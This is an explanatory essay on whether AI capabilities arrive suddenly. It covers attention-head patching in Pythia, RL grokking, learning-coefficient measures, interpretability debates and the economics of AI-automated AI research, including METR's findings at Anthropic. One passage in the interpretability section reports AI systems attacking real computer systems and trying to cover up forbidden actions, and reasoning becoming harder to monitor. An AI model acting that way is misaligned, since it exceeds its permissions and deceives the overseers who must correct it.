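In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when abilities appear during the training of ordinary language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks were copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They counted an ability as emerged when the right token became the model's most probable answer.

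All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million eventually learned the copying task, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. Luck therefore affects both whether and when an ability appears. The probability of the right token also stayed very low and then jumped, so the suddenness did not come from counting only the top answer.

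To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one, leaving all the parameters as they were. This is called patching.
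3. They measured how much the probability of the right token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They selected up to 16 heads with the largest effects and patched them together.

With these patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint could usually do the task. Patching more heads worked better than patching a few. In the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues had described. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information, but its heads did not yet attend to it.

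The patching brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or around 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia models. Any change within that interval looks abrupt, and the experiment cannot show whether the rest of the network had been ready for much longer. Each main result also comes from a single prompt, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that same prompt. Heads selected for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so the mechanism is partly shared, but some of it may be specific to one prompt.

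Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, the network had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, it began to learn almost at once. The rule for combining the cells was the same in short and long rows, so the hard part was finding the right cells. On both artificial tasks, models with more heads learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance of finding the pattern. This could also be why larger language models gain abilities earlier.

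### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, often as pass or fail, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Schaeffer argued that pass-or-fail scoring on tests creates the appearance of emergence, but in reinforcement learning the scoring also determines what the model learns. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a 100-step problem only about once in 38,000 attempts. If it never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, and changing the test afterwards does not change what the model learned.

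Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showed what can happen when training gets past this barrier. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, programming puzzles based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. The programming language was new, so the model could not have seen solutions. The model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, and pass-or-fail training produced no improvement.

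The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when hardly any programs were fully correct. They then switched to pass-or-fail scoring. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has. The result is evidence against this, though the model might have had the ability and used it very rarely. Zero successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000, which could still be above zero.

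The jump also depended on how the researchers trained the model. On a harder group of puzzles, the same partial credit never raised the success rate above zero. In another experiment, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the original ones, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have had to know which practice puzzles used the right skills.

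Real training usually mixes easy and hard problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such mixtures mathematically, using a simplified transformer that can already do single steps and has to learn to chain them. If each group of problems is only a few times longer than the last, progress on one group makes the next learnable before the model has mastered the first, and training advances steadily. If the gap is large, the model has to solve the shorter problems almost perfectly before it begins to succeed on the longer ones, so progress alternates between long plateaus and sudden jumps.

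The team found the same pattern when training models to multiply. When the number lengths in training increased gradually, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When the range had large gaps, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved. So a developer can sometimes make a sudden improvement gradual by adding problems of intermediate difficulty. This may be hard at the frontier, where the intermediate problems may be unknown.

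### Whether one jump could survive averaging

Most jumps in single skills should disappear in an average over many skills. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have observed grokking during the pretraining of large language models, with different capabilities changing at different times. Sun and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks mix a few very hard problems with many easier ones, so a breakthrough on the hard ones barely moves the average score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a sudden change in word use that did not show up in the loss curve, but the evidence is from one model with 3.6 million parameters.

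Induction heads are an exception, because their formation coincides with a visible bump in the total training loss, even though that loss is an average over many thousands of tokens. The skill they provide is useful wherever a text repeats itself, as nearly all texts do. In the quantization model, a jump can be visible if the skill is near the top of the frequency ranking, and a large network learns such skills early. In large models the bump comes only 1% to 2% of the way through training, long before a company releases the model, so it does not appear as a leap between releases.

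A later model's abilities could still jump if many skills depended on the same missing part. Suppose there are 100 skills, and the next model has an even chance of gaining each one. If it gains them independently, it will almost always gain between 35 and 65. If the skills instead fall into five independent groups of 20, and each group arrives all at once, there is a 37.5% chance that the model will gain at most 20 or at least 80. The average is 50 in both cases, but the model is far more likely to land well below or well above the trend when skills arrive in groups.

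Sun and colleagues observed something like this on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-4B on six kinds of programming problem about bouncing balls, with 1,000 examples of each. Its success rate across all six kinds stayed near zero, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. All six required programs that handled collisions correctly, so one improvement could help with all of them. The model also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had only practised separately, up from almost none before. It still scored below 10% on the hardest versions, and it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different approach.

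A broad index of leading models would show a similar jump only if the missing part mattered to many of its benchmarks and arrived between one release and the next. Better planning over long tasks could cause such a jump, but nobody has shown that it depends on a single part that a network gains suddenly. An index may also weight skills very differently from training loss. A skill that is rare in ordinary text, such as finding flaws in software, could have almost no effect on the loss and still change scores on several benchmarks at once.

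The evidence from inside networks comes mostly from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest Pythia model in the patching experiment had 410 million parameters, and the abilities tested were elementary. Larger models learn such simple skills earlier and more reliably, so luck should matter less for them. No one knows whether luck matters as much for skills that a leading model can barely learn, because finding out would require training that model many times.

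## Whether looking inside models helps to foresee new abilities

Researchers found the attention heads that networks use for copying, and the rotations they use for clock addition, by studying networks that could already do these things. Interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings) would be more useful to forecasters if it also worked while an ability is forming or before it starts to form.

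| Achievement | What researchers need | Where they stand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an ability after it appears | The finished network, and experiments that remove or alter the parts that seem to produce the ability | They can do this for simple skills in small models, and partly in larger ones |
| Detecting an ability while it forms | Checkpoints from training, and a measure that moves before the test score does | They have mostly done this in hindsight, with measures built from the finished network |
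| Predicting an ability beforehand | A rule that gives the ability and its timing from a network that does not have it yet | They have done this for a few known skills in simplified networks |

Muşat and colleagues' rule for how text length affects the time an induction head takes to form belongs in the last row. It is a real prediction, but it concerns a skill that other researchers had already found and explained.

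### Measuring an ability as it forms

Nanda and colleagues' measures for the clock-addition network depended on the five frequencies they found in the finished network. A network trained from a different random seed may use other frequencies. But someone who knows that such networks add by rotation can watch the next one for any small group of frequencies that grows stronger. Explaining an ability in one network can therefore help researchers detect the same ability in a similar network. It does not help with an ability that no network has had before, because nobody knows what its mechanism will look like.

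The local learning coefficient is a measure that does not depend on knowing the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The coefficient, written λ, estimates how complex the network's current solution is from how precisely training has to set the parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

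V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. Take a model with one parameter, w, whose best value is zero. If the loss rises as w², the settings within ε of the best loss form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, which is much flatter near zero, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its width but the second only to half. A low λ means that the parameters can vary a good deal without harm, which is a sign of a simple solution.

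Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint, move the parameters around at random while keeping them close to where they began, and record how much worse the loss gets on average. With n training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and divided its training into five stages, using the points where λ levelled off or turned. They used other measurements to find out what the network had learned in each stage. It first learned pairs of neighbouring words, then longer common phrases. It next developed the heads that mark each word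 with the one before it, and then the induction heads. The loss curve alone would not have shown all of the boundaries between these stages.

This is good evidence that λ can reveal a change in what a network is doing, but because λ is a single number, it does not identify the new ability. Hoogland's team set the boundaries between stages after they had the whole curve. Someone following the run live would have had to decide whether a bend was the start of a new stage or noise in the estimate.

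Singular learning theory does offer a way to predict a switch between two solutions. A learner that weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data tends to prefer the solution with the lower value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 20, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 120. The formula gives both solutions the same value when 0.05 × n = 100 × ln n, at about 20,000 examples. The learner uses the simple solution below that number and switches to the complex one above it. To forecast a switch with the formula, researchers would need the loss and λ of a solution that the network has not found yet. Ordinary training also adjusts one set of parameters step by step, so a network may keep the old solution long after the formula predicts a switch.

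### Comparing a model before and after a change

Another approach is to compare two versions of a model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that tools made for a single version cannot explain a change in behaviour. A feature found to drive the new model's answers may also have been present in the old model.

They count a change as a behavioural shift if a chosen measure moves by more than a chosen threshold. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 85% of emergencies. The rate is 90% after training on medical facts and 20% after its developers prompt it to reason step by step. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change counts. An explanation would have to show what the new prompt changed, for instance that the model gives more weight to words like "mild" and less to "chest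 pain".

Existing tools each explain part of how a model has changed. Some measure how similar two models' activations are, meaning the numbers inside each network as it processes text. These measurements show where the models differ, but not whether the difference affects behaviour. Sparse autoencoders translate activations into combinations of a few "features" from a long learned list. They can show which features changed, but not whether a particular round of training was responsible. Patching, which replaces some activations and observes the effect, can establish a cause, but outside auditors may find the result hard to understand. Ciaperoni and colleagues want researchers to run placebo controls to separate the effect of one intervention from the drift that any training causes.

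The most relevant of their requirements for forecasting is "onset localisation", which means using checkpoints saved during training to find when the internal cause of a change in behaviour first appeared. If the cause regularly appeared before the behaviour changed, developers could look for it in their next model. But the method starts from a change that someone has already measured, so it cannot give warning the first time.

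### From complete explanation to monitoring

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users routinely discover new capabilities in a large model years after its training. They hoped that reverse-engineering transformers might help explain current safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models not yet built. They started with attention-only models of at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96.

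Progress on larger models was uneven. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers had a breakthrough in 2023, when they began to map concepts to combinations of neurons instead of single ones, but by 2024 and 2025 the maps had disappointed them. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text or to text with no obvious connection. Simpler methods usually worked as well for practical tasks such as lie detection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concludes that researchers must solve many problems before the field can deliver most of its benefits.

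Two leading teams have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by splitting them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months.

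Lindsey's reasons also include new demands on the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models may therefore increasingly use abilities that their text doesn't show.

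Translating a model's activations into words has gone better. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, one part describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, and the descriptions become more informative as the match improves. Even with a close match, a description may be false, because the two parts could come to rely on wording that misleads a human reader. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

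These tools help researchers more with detecting abilities than with predicting them. They can reveal what a model is computing while it handles a given input, but they may not reveal an ability that no input calls on. Lindsey mentions one predictive aim, anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment, but this concerns what a model will tend to do rather than what it will be able to do.

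### The argument that networks are already readable

Seven weeks before Lindsey's update, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks researchers gave up on reading individual neurons too early.

They had given up because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, had already pointed out that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Cammarata, who helped propose the superposition theory, now believes most of the evidence for it was misread.

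Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He realised that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He calls the usual pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

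In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, as two poles. Roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

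A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%, though a more generous standard might explain some of it. Neel Nanda, who led the clock-addition study and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports this objection and Nanda's view that the essay does not significantly change the big picture. thezvi considers the essay an important advance but warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as measurements of the same thing. Goodfire had not yet published the technical paper when these critics responded.

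Part of the argument has independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a behaviour takes no more ordinary neurons than it takes features from sparse autoencoders. This makes neurons a reasonable unit to study, though it does not establish that most of them have one meaning.

Nanda's other objection, which matters more for forecasting, is that researchers may understand each neuron and still miss what several neurons do together. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and an ability may depend on dozens of neurons at once. If an ability used 50 randomly chosen poles in Qwen3-32B, and 90% of the model's poles were readable, the chance that researchers could read all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If 97% were readable, the chance would be about 22%. A model can therefore be mostly readable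 while most of its abilities are not fully explained, although an explanation can tolerate a few gaps.

Cammarata expects reading a network to get easier with each neuron researchers understand, because that neuron limits what its neighbours could mean. He also suggests that reading networks directly might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this highly speculative. If he is right, researchers could read successive checkpoints and notice new concepts as they form. They would still need a theory of which concepts training will add next, which his audits of finished models do not provide. He could test how well his method predicts new abilities by reading a checkpoint that fails at several tasks, publishing a forecast of which task it will learn first, and then continuing the training.

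AI researchers were doubtful about much more modest kinds of understanding. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To count, the AI had to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people could understand, whether or not the decision was right. Of those asked, 26% answered "very unlikely" and 35% "unlikely", together the 61% mentioned earlier. Another 20% gave even odds, 15% answered "likely" and 5% "very likely".

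Respondents to the same survey gave a median estimate of an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. That suggests some hope of progress, although "some" systems is an easier target than "typical" ones. Both questions are about explanation, and an AI system could give truthful reasons for everything it did without being able to predict what its successor could do.

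### What ignorance of the inner workings justifies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Some people therefore expect sudden gains in ability, since a system that nobody understands might do anything next. Others conclude that nobody can justify any confident forecast.

Arguments for the first conclusion often start with the reasonable point that AI can surprise people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies do not know exactly how their models think, or what the models can do when working on their own with other AI agents. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi warned that AI will gain capabilities in ways his readers were not considering, and that nobody should assume it will be confined to a fixed list of tasks. Both are good reasons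 to expect surprises, but surprising gains need not be discontinuous.

Ignorance of how models work would be evidence for sudden gains only if it were more common where progress is sudden than where it is smooth. Studies of training do not suggest this. Researchers could not explain in detail how Du and colleagues' models learned either the eight benchmarks on which scores rose steadily or the four on which scores stayed flat and then rose. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* disputes that building something without understanding it is unprecedented, because steam engines worked long before anyone knew why. Engine builders had no theory of heat when James Watt's separate condenser cut fuel use by more than half, or during the decades of small improvements before and after it. Their ignorance was much the same throughout, so it cannot explain why some gains were large and others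 small.

Not knowing how AI models work should make forecasts less precise, which raises the estimated chance of a leap. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability index to rise by 14 points next year, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the chance of a rise of more than 28 points is about 0.3%. If the forecaster is less certain and doubles the standard deviation to 10, that chance becomes 8%, but the chance that the index will not rise at all increases by the same amount. Not knowing how models work is therefore as much a reason to take a stall seriously as to prepare for a leap. To think a leap more likely than a stall, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as a known process that speeds up progress.

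Some confident forecasts are justified without looking inside a model. Scaling laws predict the loss of a somewhat larger model well, and Snell and colleagues used test scores alone to predict when four abilities would appear. Life insurers likewise forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing the cause of each death. Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee a forecast either. Nanda and colleagues worked out exactly how their network did addition but still could not predict when its test score would jump.

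The claim is much stronger for specific new abilities and for distant dates. A trend is reliable only while the process behind it stays the same, and a forecaster who does not know that process may not notice when it changes. Forecasters could not tell from the Epoch index's trend before September 2024 that reasoning models would more than double its slope. This objection applies as much to confident forecasts of steady progress as to those of a leap.

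## Acceleration from AI systems that do AI research

The process behind AI progress may be changing again, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that people have already used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, to help write code for new AI systems, and to run experiments that improve those systems step by step. This is the feedback loop that Good and Bostrom described, and it could accelerate progress without any change in how networks learn.

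Experts now discuss AI systems that do AI research more than any other route to rapid capability gains. This route depends more on the economics of research than on a theory of neural networks.

### The simplest model

Suppose AI has taken over AI research completely and the number of computer chips stays fixed. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that each chip can do, and let R be cumulative research effort, which counts all the research done so far. The two are linked by

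S = R^r

where r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of R. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the crucial question in plain words: if research effort doubles while the number of chips stays the same, do the algorithms at least double in quality?

Because AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers:

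dR/dt = k × S

The constant k sets the starting pace. In the table, S and R both start at 1 and k is 1 per year, so at the starting pace the AI researchers would take a year to do as much research as had been done before.

| r | S after t years | First doubling of S | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + t/2 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | e^t | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
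| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)³ | 5.0 months | 3.9 months | 3.1 months |

Each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the one before. When r is 0.5, a doubling of R makes the AI workforce only 41% larger, so the next doubling takes longer. When r is 1, the workforce also doubles, so the next doubling of R takes the same time. When r is 1.5, the workforce grows 2.8-fold, so the next doubling takes less time. The formula for r = 1.5 reaches infinity after two years, which is impossible, so something left out of the model would have to stop the growth before then.

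*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses an even simpler model, in which AI research capability improves at a rate proportional to its current level and so grows exponentially. Lermen describes this growth as following even from conservative assumptions. But the model is equivalent to setting r to 1. If r were 0.5, the same loop would produce linear growth, so the assumption is conservative only if r is probably higher than 1.

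Past research offers some evidence about r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/8, or 1.5. If effort instead doubles every six months, r is 0.75. Nobody has a good record of effort, however. Companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments during the same years, so crediting researchers with all the gains overestimates r. 80,000 Hours concludes from the available estimates that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

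The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it starts. Suppose r is 0.5, but automation increases research so much that k is 100 instead of 1. Efficiency would then be 51 times higher after one year. Lermen cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency doubles about every eight months, and at that rate a 51-fold gain takes nearly four years. So an intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress compressed into months, can happen even when r is below 1. But it would fade quickly. The next doubling would take another year, and the one after that two years. If r is instead 1.5 and k is 0.1, progress speeds up over time, but the first doubling takes more than four years.

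### What the model leaves out

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If there aren't enough chips to test their ideas, adding more researchers achieves little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments and low if it cannot. In a standard economic formula that weights researchers and computing power equally, having a thousand times as many researchers without any more chips multiplies research output by about 266 if the elasticity is 2, but by slightly less than 2 if it is 0.5.

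In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula, which gave conflicting results. In the basic version, researchers could easily substitute for computing power. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading models and therefore of the experiments needed to improve them, the two were complements, so a shortage of one limited the use of the other. Four companies over ten years provide little data for choosing between these versions, and none of the companies had an AI workforce during that period.

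Some tasks may also be hard to automate, though the simple model assumes that humans do nothing. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of the work instantly and humans did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The model also ignores training time. A company whose main training runs last three months can produce at most four generations of a model a year, however quickly its AI researchers come up with ideas, unless it uses some of the efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

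The returns may also fall, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If r fell from 1.5 to 0.5 after the third doubling in the table, the next doubling would take a year and the one after that two years. Three doublings, each faster than the last, would therefore be poor evidence that the fourth will be faster still.

The model keeps hardware fixed, which leaves out a source of faster progress. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If hardware grows at that rate and r is 0.5, software efficiency also settles into doubling every seven months, which is close to its recent pace. Growing hardware can therefore keep progress fast where software alone could not, but this steady growth would not be a runaway loop.

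### How strong the loop is today

The model describes full automation, which no company has reached. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that applies earlier, while AI and humans do research together. By its very rough estimate, AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each point the best model gained on the Epoch index made researchers more than 15% more productive. The paper gives the example of a company that switches from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

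The 15% figure can be derived from the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of computing power, so a one-point rise requires an efficiency gain of roughly 1/6.5, or 15%. If r is 1, then after each 15% gain in efficiency, the next one requires 15% more research, and the loop sustains itself only if the better model supplies at least that increase. If r were 0.5, the required increase would be about twice as large.

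To meet this condition with the index rising by 14 points a year, AI would have to multiply research productivity by about seven every year (1.15^14 ≈ 7). Cunningham and colleagues considered a claim that AI had made researchers four times as productive. They think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were true, productivity would have risen by only 9% for each index point, short of the required 15%. In July 2026, they tentatively concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. AI could already have been speeding up research by then, since the condition concerns whether the speed-up keeps growing.

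Two months later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which emphasises what could happen once AI takes over more of the work. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They also include OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's Clark and Tom Davidson of Forethought, so the paper does not independently confirm the forecasts those three have made elsewhere.

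According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people work on leading AI systems today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary, but think it suggests that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

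*AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. If it took four weeks, progress would be about 13 times as fast as normal. According to the article, the people who issued the warning consider an explosion far from certain. They say that limits on computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent it.

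The growth from thousands of researchers to millions is the least controversial part of this argument, since it follows from the number of chips once AI can do the job. How much those millions would achieve is much less certain. In the example above, a thousandfold increase in researchers raised output either 266-fold or less than twofold, depending on the elasticity of substitution. A 13-fold speed-up is possible in the first case, but in the second it is possible only if the AI researchers also find ways to get far more out of each experiment.

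### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed measurement of this acceleration inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

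Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that share very uncertain. It also thinks other causes were important in late 2025.

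Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's risk report from August, three months earlier, described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The two statements are compatible because only the later one compares the current pace with that of an earlier period. If the pace of research rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of that rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because researchers were already using AI in the earlier period.

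Other explanations for the acceleration are harder to rule out. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists several reasons METR might have overestimated the acceleration. Causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought, the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

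Whether the data show an acceleration depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Both changes depend heavily on a few recent models that nobody outside the company can test.

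The public also has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement carries some weight because he knows the removed evidence, though he works for the company being assessed. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

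METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A bottleneck may also be invisible until a company reaches it. For example, if human researchers still produce fewer ideas than the available chips can test, computing power will not look scarce, but it may become scarce once AI produces ideas in large numbers.

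### Code, surveys and supervision

Anthropic's other figures for automation vary widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's strongest internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because finishing individual tasks much faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

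The polls would still matter if they were even roughly right about the change over time. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% for each index point, a doubling of productivity corresponds to five points. If the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the reported gains would meet the condition that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration. But this assumes that the productivity of individual staff reflects the productivity of research as a whole, which METR doubts.

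Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who compared the figure with code output in 2021 to 2024, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, one of which is that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, most of the eightfold increase disappears.

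Anthropic also tracks how much work AI does with little supervision. GovAI reports that this was 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Even if that 26% took no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law (1 ÷ 0.74). The rest of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with their own work. This fits what staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and not through contributions it makes entirely by itself.

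Two figures, 1% and 26%, are too few to show the shape of the curve, so they cannot establish that a rapid takeover has begun. The share would reach 90% around September 2027 if it grows in a straight line, or around January 2027 if it follows the S-shaped curve that is usual when a new technology spreads. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. According to McCandlish, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If those contributions make up a small share of the hours, humans might still have to do the slowest part of the work even at 90% automation.

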